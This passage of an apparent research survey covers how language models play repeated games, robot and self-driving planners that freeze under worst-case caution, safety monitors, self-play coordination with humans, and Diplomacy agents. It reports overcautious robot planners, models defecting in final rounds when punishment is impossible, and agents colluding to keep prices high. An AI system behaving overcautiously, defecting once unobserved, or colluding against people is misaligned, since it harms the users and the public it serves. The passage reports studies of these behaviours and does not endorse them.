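Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who adapts better. They had six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play 50 rounds against each of two rule-following programs. Against one, the models averaged 4.5 more wins than losses, and people averaged 2 more. Against the other, people averaged 6.4 more wins than losses, while the models averaged 6.4 more losses than wins. The models mostly kept the same habits against both programs.

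The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Wang and colleagues' best models were newer and had six times as many rounds to learn in, and the fixed-rule programs they faced kept to their patterns 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' programs did so 80% of the time after a win or loss and moved at random after a tie, and each model played only three games against each program. The age of the models probably matters most, because Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. However, one recent open model, gpt-oss 120B, got worse as Wang and colleagues' games went on, much as the updates of Sobotka and colleagues' models did.

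### Cooperation with language models

An agent's counterpart may also be a language model. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a survey of fifteen studies, found that models were generally either fairer and more cooperative than people or closer to equilibrium, depending on the game. In one of these studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

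Not all newer models fit that description. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three of the models in ten-round games.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
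|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat and usually kept cooperating in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish it. People do so only 10% to 20% of the time in such games, according to Affonso. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more often than not through the ninth round and then always defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the other player defected (22%) than after the other player cooperated (14%), which hardly any theory would predict.

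The overall rates are not strictly comparable because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the cheaper models also played each other. A model that copies its partner will look more cooperative when its partners cooperate. The difference in partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behavior, however, because it defected almost every time even after its partner had cooperated.

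Cooperation also changed between versions of similar products, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini and rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that learned how a supplier's software behaves could have an outdated model after an unannounced upgrade.

The wording of the game can matter as much as the version. Zheng and colleagues told models either that the game had one round or that the chance of another round was zero. Both wordings describe the same game, and people cooperated about 10% of the time with each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time with the first wording and 100% with the second. As the chance of another round rose from zero to 75%, people's cooperation rose from 9% to 38%, while the models' average rose only from 33% to 38%.

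Small open models differ from people in other ways. In Gao and Raffo's *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several of them cooperated more than 80% of the time in a version with shuffled partners, where people averaged 28.5%. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 played a ten-round public-goods game. Human contributions decline in this game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size. The models gave more when told that the game had no fixed end, but they didn't give less in the last round even when the instructions pointed it out. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection shows that not all language models behave this way.

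Coordination varies less between models, with rates from 62% to 85% for Affonso's 25 models across six games. This similarity doesn't mean that the models play like people. Teo's survey cites a study by Akata and colleagues in which models including GPT-4 did poorly at games like Monica and Gary's choice between a film and a football match.

### A separate prior for language models

A prior fitted to people is therefore a poor starting point for a language model. The mixture suggested for strangers, with about half returning cooperation and a third taking what they can, errs in opposite directions for GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6. It also assumes more variety than there may be among agents that use the same model. An agent that trusts a hundred human suppliers can expect about half to repay it, so its gains partly offset its losses. If all hundred suppliers use the same model with similar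 instructions, nearly all of them may repay it, or nearly none.

The same uniformity makes language models quicker to learn about. Suppose an agent thinks its counterpart is equally likely to behave like Claude Opus 4.6 or like GPT-5 Nano. If the agent cooperates and the counterpart then cooperates, the chance that it behaves like Claude Opus 4.6 rises to 98%. If the counterpart defects instead, the chance falls to 7%. Five honest deliveries from the human supplier in the previous section revealed much less than this single response. What the agent learns from one copy of a model also applies, at least roughly, to the other copies.

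However, a good record says little about the last round, since Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 can look alike until then. The agent also needs to allow for instructions. A company can tell its agent to bargain hard, and Affonso didn't test the effect of different goals on a large scale. A sensible prior would keep separate records for each model version where the agent can identify it, and otherwise give substantial weight to both very high and very low cooperation. (Cooperation between agents isn't always good for people, because sellers' agents can also cooperate to keep prices high.)

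### What people expect from language models

People also play differently when they know they face a language model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person version of the two-thirds game, first with other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. The winner received £3. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4% to 15%.

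Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. This expectation is strange, because the prize is £3 however many people share it, so the group gains nothing by cooperating.

Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, actually chose 50. The students' mistake therefore didn't hurt their results, since any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose 0, for example, faced a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Alekseenko and colleagues tested, would have come closer to what the students expected.

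Practice may explain part of the change, because every student played against people first. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session that began with the relevant game against people, the difference in average guesses shrank from 6 to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zero guesses still rose by about as much, from 6% to 17%, but with fewer students the rise was significant only at the 10% level.

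If the effect is real, people play slightly differently against an agent they know is an AI than against each other. In a competitive game, such an agent should expect them to play somewhat closer to equilibrium than data on games between people suggest. Expecting AI agents to cooperate is riskier for people. Someone who has dealt with Claude Opus 4.6 may reasonably expect the next agent to return a favour, but GPT-5 Nano almost never would.

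## Whether worst-case planning makes agents overcautious: evidence from driving and robots

Unlike an agent that negotiates by message, a car or robot that moves among people can't take its time to find out whom it is dealing with. It has to predict their actions several times a second, and a wrong prediction can injure someone, so its designers have good reason to guard against a wide range of behaviour, even if most of it rarely happens.

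### The freezing robot problem

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. According to *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024), it arises when a robot in a complex setting finds every way forward unsafe and either stops or makes needless detours.

The trouble begins when the robot predicts each person's path separately. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each person's speed and direction become, so the area the person might occupy grows. Suppose five people are in a room of 20 square metres. If each could be anywhere within half a metre of the predicted spot, these areas cover at most a fifth of the floor. If that distance doubles to a metre a few seconds later, they could cover almost four-fifths. Nearly every route across the room then passes through a place where somebody might be.

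Many engineers tried to solve this with better predictions, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better predictions are not enough. Even if a robot knew exactly where everyone would walk if it were not there, it would treat those paths as fixed obstacles. Each extra person would leave it less room, so its best route would get worse as the crowd grew. It would have to go all the way round a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, even though they would probably let it through, because people in crowds make room for one another.

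Trautman's remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd. The method starts with separate predictions for everyone, including the robot. It then adjusts the probability of each combination of paths, multiplying it by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α*e*^(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the width of the safety margin and α sets its strength. If α is 0.99 and *h* is half a metre, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.87 when they are a metre apart and almost 1 at two metres. This makes the combinations of paths in which everyone shifts a little the most likely, and the robot follows its own path from the most likely combination. If someone doesn't make room, the robot's observations of that person eventually outweigh its expectation that they will, and it goes around them. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people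 always give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

### Trials in a crowded cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested these ideas in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In 488 runs, a robot tried to cross six metres of floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

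A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the cooperative planner. These figures overstate the cooperative planner's advantage, because a smaller share of its runs were in the densest crowds. Its results imply that with the other planner's mix of crowd densities, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, roughly half the other planner's rate. The operator walked close to the robot, which probably affected the crowd, and had to judge when a collision was imminent.

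Keeping away from people was itself dangerous. The planner that assumed people would not cooperate often made the robot creep along walls that it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting.

A third planner moved straight ahead at the highest safe speed. It was always safe by design, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Robots lose much of their efficiency well before they stop altogether. Sun and colleagues cite a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 people per square metre, which gives each person five square metres of floor, and 0.55.

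People steering the same robot by remote control completed 85 runs without an emergency stop and did better than every automatic planner at every crowd density. This is good evidence that the third planner was overcautious, because the same robot could cross the same room faster without endangering anyone. Stopping can also make matters worse because, as Trautman and colleagues point out, people can't easily tell whether a motionless robot is waiting for them or switched off.

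### Why pedestrians step out

The cafeteria's customers mostly helped the robot, but people can also take advantage of its caution. The game of chicken also fits a vehicle and a pedestrian who reach a crossing at the same time. In the table, waiting costs either of them 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad for each as losing a million seconds. The pedestrian's payoff comes first. (The numbers are invented.)

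| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

If the vehicle always yields, the pedestrian's best response is to step out, which saves 5 seconds at no risk. The vehicle's best response to someone who steps out is to yield, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and on a busy street the vehicle may never get through. Pedestrians keep stepping out because the vehicle yields, yet its records of them doing so will seem to justify its caution. If pedestrians believed that the vehicle would keep going just once in 100,000 encounters, they would lose the equivalent of 10 seconds on average by stepping out, and would do better to wait.

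Some drivers already take advantage of robotaxis' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a woman who goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows a Waymo robotaxi will stop. This is only an anecdote, so it is weak evidence of how many people do the same.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield. In their model, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point in steps, and each chooses at every step whether to go fast or slow. In equilibrium both randomise, and they become more likely to yield as they get closer, but are never certain to. The threat that makes the other side yield can be the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, not only a collision.

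Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle chose its speed using the model, and a passenger held a switch that would cut the power if released. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to take small steps on marked tiles, which slowed them to about a third of their usual pace.

People yielded much as the model predicts, almost all of them within the last four metres before the meeting point. In the best fit, however, a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle, or that the figure partly measures the discomfort of a near miss. Three people forced emergency stops, and all three said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

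Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contests, but this is weak evidence of who would normally win, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close. More importantly, every participant faced a vehicle that randomised, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken more advantage of one that always yielded.

### Planning for people who respond

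Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, explain that a car that treats other drivers as opponents may freeze. If it instead plans as a leader whom the others will follow, it leaves them to avoid collisions and may drive too aggressively.

Evens and colleagues' own method treats driving as a joint effort. Each driver's objective has a private part, such as limiting steering effort, and a part that all drivers share, such as keeping a safe distance from each other. With objectives of this form, a single function captures every driver's incentives, so the car can find an equilibrium by solving one problem instead of a separate one for each driver. The car also updates its estimate of what the other drivers want as it watches them. They tested the method in simulated highway merging.

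A plan that relies on another driver's cooperation can fail if that driver is looking at a phone. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing the *safety monitor*, a program that takes over from the planner when a collision is imminent. A traditional monitor computes every position from which the car is not guaranteed to avoid a collision if the other driver does the worst possible thing, and it takes over when the car reaches the edge of this unsafe set.

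The new monitor guards only against behaviour to which its model assigns a reasonably high probability. In the model, the other driver is either a leader or a follower and chooses imperfectly, with probabilities given by the logit formula. The monitor uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the driver's role and the precision of the driver's choices. If the driver stops behaving as predicted, the estimated precision falls and almost any movement becomes plausible, so the unsafe set grows back towards the worst-case one.

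Tian and colleagues compared four monitors at a simulated roundabout. The override rate in the table measures how often the monitor took over.

| Monitor | Driver who fits the model | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Guards against everything | Override rate 23.3, no collisions | Override rate 42.1, no collisions |
| Expects a response and checks its confidence | 4.7, no collisions | 41.7, no collisions |
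| Expects a response but never doubts its model | Not reported | 11.3, collisions in 25% of encounters |
| Checks its confidence but expects no response | 24.7, no collisions | Not reported |

Both features are necessary, because a monitor that never lowers its confidence in its model is dangerous with a distracted driver, and one that predicts no response is about as cautious as worst-case planning. The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on delay. Each of the main comparisons used 20 encounters, and a monitor that allowed a collision in 10% of encounters would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20 without one.

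They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human-driven cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The new monitor classed significantly fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, and its unsafe sets were significantly smaller. But it was still more cautious than real drivers, who entered positions it would have forbidden even though it was given the limits of what the other driver was about to do. This supports the claim that worst-case planning is overcautious in ordinary traffic. It doesn't show how many crashes either monitor would prevent, because recorded cars can't react.

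### Probing before acting

Waiting for a driver to reveal something can take a long time, so a car may do better to test the driver. It could edge forward at a junction and see whether the other car slows down. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, describe a controller that decides how much of this to do. It estimates how aggressive the other driver is, and calculates its *clarity*:

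clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)

Clarity is close to 1 when the car's estimate is nearly certain. When clarity is low, the controller gives more weight to informative movements and keeps a larger safety margin. Both effects fade as clarity rises, so the car stops probing without a separate stopping rule.

In 500 simulated lane merges, the new controller succeeded 94.6% of the time and collided 1.2% of the time. The best of four rival methods succeeded 92.6% of the time, collided 1.4% of the time and was about half a second faster. The difference in collisions is six crashes versus seven, which is too small to show that the new controller is safer than its closest rival.

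A second set of 2,880 simulations, in which the researchers removed parts of the controller, is more revealing about caution.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 seconds |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 seconds |
| Probes, but doesn't adapt its margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 seconds |
| Probes and adapts its margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 seconds |

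The controller with a fixed margin had the fewest collisions and was the slowest. The full controller had about one more collision per 250 runs and was 2.3 seconds faster per run, which saves less than ten minutes over 250 runs. Few people would accept a real car crash to save ten minutes. But the fixed margin has another drawback, which is that 12.8% of its runs ended in neither success nor a collision, compared with 6.2% for the full controller.

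All these simulations involved only two vehicles, and the other driver's character never changed. On a real road, edging forward may change how the other driver behaves, so the car would partly be measuring the effect of its own movement.

### Waymo's change of driving style

In 2025, Waymo made its cars drive less timidly. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive" (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, reports Ludwick's example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. The rules forbid crossing the double yellow line to pass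 the truck, but human drivers carefully do so, and now Waymo's cars do too.

David Margines, another product director, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. SFist reported Waymo's claim that its data show more human-like driving has made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. The cars had begun, for example, to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, which many drivers do although it is technically illegal.

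Some people disliked the change. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that he was caught off guard when a car accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) describes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns, and Wilkins adds reports of cars running red lights. Police in California could not ticket a driverless car at the time, so traffic citations don't measure how common such violations were.

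Wilkins also links the new style to the deaths or injuries of two animals and to a car that drove into a police standoff, but gives no evidence that the earlier software would have acted differently. It is also unclear whether the cars' earlier cautious driving came from worst-case planning or from following every traffic rule strictly.

The injury figures remain good. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's latest published total is 271.3 million miles through June.

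Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, before the change. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The 68% and 82% figures are based on different kinds of crash, so the higher figure doesn't show that assertive driving is safer.

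Most of Waymo's miles came after 2024, so the new driving style is unlikely to have eliminated the cars' safety advantage. A smaller effect in either direction would be hard to detect, because the company was also updating its software and adding cities. Injury figures leave out pedestrians who were startled but unhurt.

### When caution is worth the delay

Cautious planners can be right to accept many delays to avoid one collision. With the payoffs in the crossing game, a vehicle should wait if the chance that someone will step out exceeds one in 200,000. A vehicle that always waits could cause 199,999 unnecessary delays for each collision it prevents and still do as well as one that never waits.

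Such small chances are also hard to measure. From two hundred recorded encounters, a designer cannot tell a risk of one in 200,000 from a risk ten times as high, and the difference would decide whether the vehicle should wait. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep a worst-case monitor in reserve, as Tian and colleagues do.

The argument is weaker for slow machines. The cafeteria robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second. If bumping into someone at that speed is as bad as losing 500 seconds, and waiting takes 5 seconds, the robot should keep moving unless the chance of contact is above 1%. A few hundred trials can give a useful estimate of a risk that size. A delivery robot that uses the same safety margins as a car will therefore spend much of its time waiting for people who would have stepped aside.

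## How agents trained by self-play do with human partners

When a delivery robot meets someone in a narrow corridor, they pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, and block each other otherwise. Neither can gain by making the other worse off, so the robot doesn't have to guard against the person and only has to predict which side they will take.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
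|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a company trains the robot by self-play, and the untrained program happens to keep left 51% of the time. Against a copy of itself, it scores 0.51 on average when it keeps left and 0.49 when it keeps right. Training therefore makes it keep left slightly more often, which raises the average score for keeping left, until the robot always keeps left and scores 1 with its copy. A second training run that happens to start at 49% produces a robot that always keeps right and also scores 1 with its copy. When robots from the two runs meet, they score 0, while two untrained robots would have scored about 0.5.

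Both runs found a Nash equilibrium, but chance determined which of the two each run found, and each robot then treats strangers as copies of itself. Larger games allow odder conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

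Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game even if the opponent makes mistakes, but it can do badly in a cooperative game if the partner makes mistakes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent aims for a payoff of 8, which requires the human's help, and gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points as a team for each soup they serve. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the recordings. One network served as the practice partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

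Agents trained by self-play, or in a population that trained together, scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the simulated human, they had trouble matching even a network that simply imitated people. The agent trained with a human model scored far higher. Sixty people then each played with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated human could not do.

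Some failures were easy to see. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

A slightly wrong human model can also hurt an agent's performance. Carroll and colleagues built an agent that calculated its moves from a human model instead of learning by practice. It did well with the exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops with the model made from the other half of the recordings.

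The main result has another possible explanation. The imitation network behaved erratically, so practising with it may have taught the agent to cope with variety in general rather than anything specific about people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play across many different kitchens might recover most of the loss.

### Doing without human data

Collecting human games is expensive, so other researchers tried to remove private conventions from self-play itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one such method with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score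 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

*Other-play* finds the tenth lever by randomly relabelling, for one of the two copies, everything in the game that is interchangeable. The copies can then no longer agree on "the third lever". If *J* is the team's score and φ is a relabelling, the agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

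This doesn't help in the corridor, where left and right are interchangeable and no strategy can average more than 0.5. People choose a side by local custom, which other-play is designed to ignore.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25, and the colours are interchangeable. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

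| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 at Hanabi with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so scores between separately trained agents are a poor guide to how an agent will do with people.

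Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the practice partners instead. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of training. Agents from separate runs had different conventions, and those saved at different stages had different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved partners. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

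The new agent did much better when its practice partners included unfinished ones. With a simulated human, the agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. In effect, the unfinished partners gave the agent a crude model of bounded rationality.

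In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. But the human model was built from half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. The result is therefore good evidence that varied practice beats a small amount of human data, but little evidence about larger amounts.

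### Diplomacy and piKL

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players simultaneously move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A unit can support another player's unit, so allies are almost essential, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to signal through their moves.

Meta's researchers had built a self-play agent called DORA that was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game it played poorly with anyone but its own copies. To fix this, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called *piKL*. It starts with a network trained to imitate human games, which gives a probability τ(*a*) for each action *a*. It then assumes that each player *i* chooses a strategy π to maximise

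*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected payoff given the others' strategies π₋ᵢ, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the strategy departs from human play:

*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

λ sets the size of the penalty. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected payoff of an action, the best strategy makes π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*)*e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ). When λ is large, the strategy stays close to human play, and when λ is near zero, it almost always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If the imitation network gave every action equal probability, the formula would be the logit formula from quantal response models, with a precision of 1/λ. So piKL is a quantal response model whose baseline is imitated human play instead of uniform random choice.

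In the corridor, suppose that people in the records keep left 80% of the time, and λ is 1. If one copy keeps left with probability *p*, the other gives left a weight of 0.8*e*^*p* and right a weight of 0.2*e*^(1 − *p*). The only value of *p* that is consistent for both copies is about 0.90, so every training run ends up favouring left. The penalty has to be strong enough to ensure this, because with a λ of 0.1, almost always keeping right is also a solution, and a run could settle there.

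In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with a λ of 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that adding planning to imitation improved predictions. In chess it helped most with stronger players, perhaps because they look further ahead.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained by self-play with piKL. Diplodocus assumes that other players have various values of λ but uses a low one for its own moves, so it expects human-like play and responds to it strongly. Two versions of Diplodocus and two older kinds of agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an equal share of the points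 would be about 14%.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, trained closer to human play | 27% | 4 points |
| Diplodocus, trained with more freedom | 26% | 4 points |
| Best response to imitated people | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA (self-play without human data) | 13% | 3 points |

Human data clearly helped, since DORA scored about half as much as Diplodocus. Diplodocus's advantage over an agent that simply plays a best response to imitated people is too small to be certain from these games. The advantage was much clearer against a pool of other programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28% and the best-response agent scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the best-response agent was fitted too closely to the imitation network's blunders, which real people make less often.

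The next agent, Cicero, played the full game, in which players exchange messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its language model on nearly 13 million messages from human games. Cicero uses piKL to predict each player's moves from the board and the conversation, plans its own moves, and writes messages that fit the plan. If a player promises to retreat, Cicero predicts a retreat with higher probability, but the prediction also depends on whether the player would benefit from breaking the promise. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, who had not been told that they were playing an AI.

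Nobody entered a version of Cicero trained without human data, so DORA's poor result is still the best evidence that such data matter. Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships with other players over the whole game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but finds that it has not mastered communication and persuasion.

Human data and planning seem to complement each other. The agent learns from the data which of many possible conventions people follow, and planning keeps it from copying people's mistakes.

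### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work supports Carroll and colleagues' suggestion about varied kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens scored higher with people than agents trained with a varied population of partners. Because the kitchen kept changing, the self-play agents gained little from learning conventions that worked in only one.

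Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. The agent also learned to predict how the kitchen would look a moment later, and doing this well required anticipating its partner. In a test with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five earlier kinds of agent, four of which had trained in the test kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the five earlier agents had trained on human data, so the test doesn't show whether such data would still help.

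Researchers can also prepare agents for human partners by training them with simulated partners that have human physical limits. Simmons, De Ath and Everson did this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), using a game in which two players steer one spacecraft. Their simulated partners take roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds to react and miss small changes in speed and angle. Agents trained with these partners matched the best alternatives in simulation, but the study with people has not yet been done.

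Simulated tests need follow-up tests with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) found that other-play agents from eleven versions of the program coordinated about as well across versions (4.85 points) as within one (4.89), but it tested only one game and included no human partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi and found that they did not always prefer the agents that scored higher with unfamiliar agents.

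Even good agents may not improve with a partner the way people do. In Overcooked studies described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs got better from game to game, while human-agent pairs stayed at the same level. The human pairs had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, so part of their improvement was catching up.

Unlike agents trained by self-play, language models learn from human text and so pick up many human conventions. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) cites work in which language models matched or beat specially trained agents in Overcooked, including with unfamiliar partners. But in the paper's own group task, the models coordinated in a fundamentally different way from people, even when they scored equally well. This is consistent with their poor performance in games like Monica and Gary's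 choice between a film and a football match.

Language models also have trouble repairing misunderstandings. In *PARLEY* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, solved one cooperative puzzle in 73% of attempts and another in 55%. Poor use of the partner's feedback was the strongest predictor of failure. With instructions on how to repair misunderstandings, the rates were 80% and 68%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

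There is much less evidence on how language models do with human partners. *CollabBench* (2026) describes their collaboration with varied partners in games as largely unexplored, and notes that most tests measure only efficiency. For now, the choice of training method depends on how much the task relies on local customs. Varied practice may be enough in a small kitchen, where a partner's next step is usually visible. But if a robot has to know which side of a corridor people walk on, it needs records of what people do there.

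## Which assumptions leave an agent open to exploitation

A robot can pass people in a corridor easily if it knows which side they use, because they want to get past it too. A guard has a harder job even when he knows which door thieves prefer, because they can watch him and switch doors. Researchers have compared assumptions about attackers in contests like the guard's, with real people choosing where to attack.

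### Guards, targets and a human attacker

In a *security game*, a defender has too few guards for all its targets, so it randomises. It commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker studies these probabilities before picking one target. If the defender guards a target with probability *x*, attacking it is worth on average

*x* × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − *x*) × (payoff if unguarded)

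The defender's average comes from the same formula with its own payoffs.

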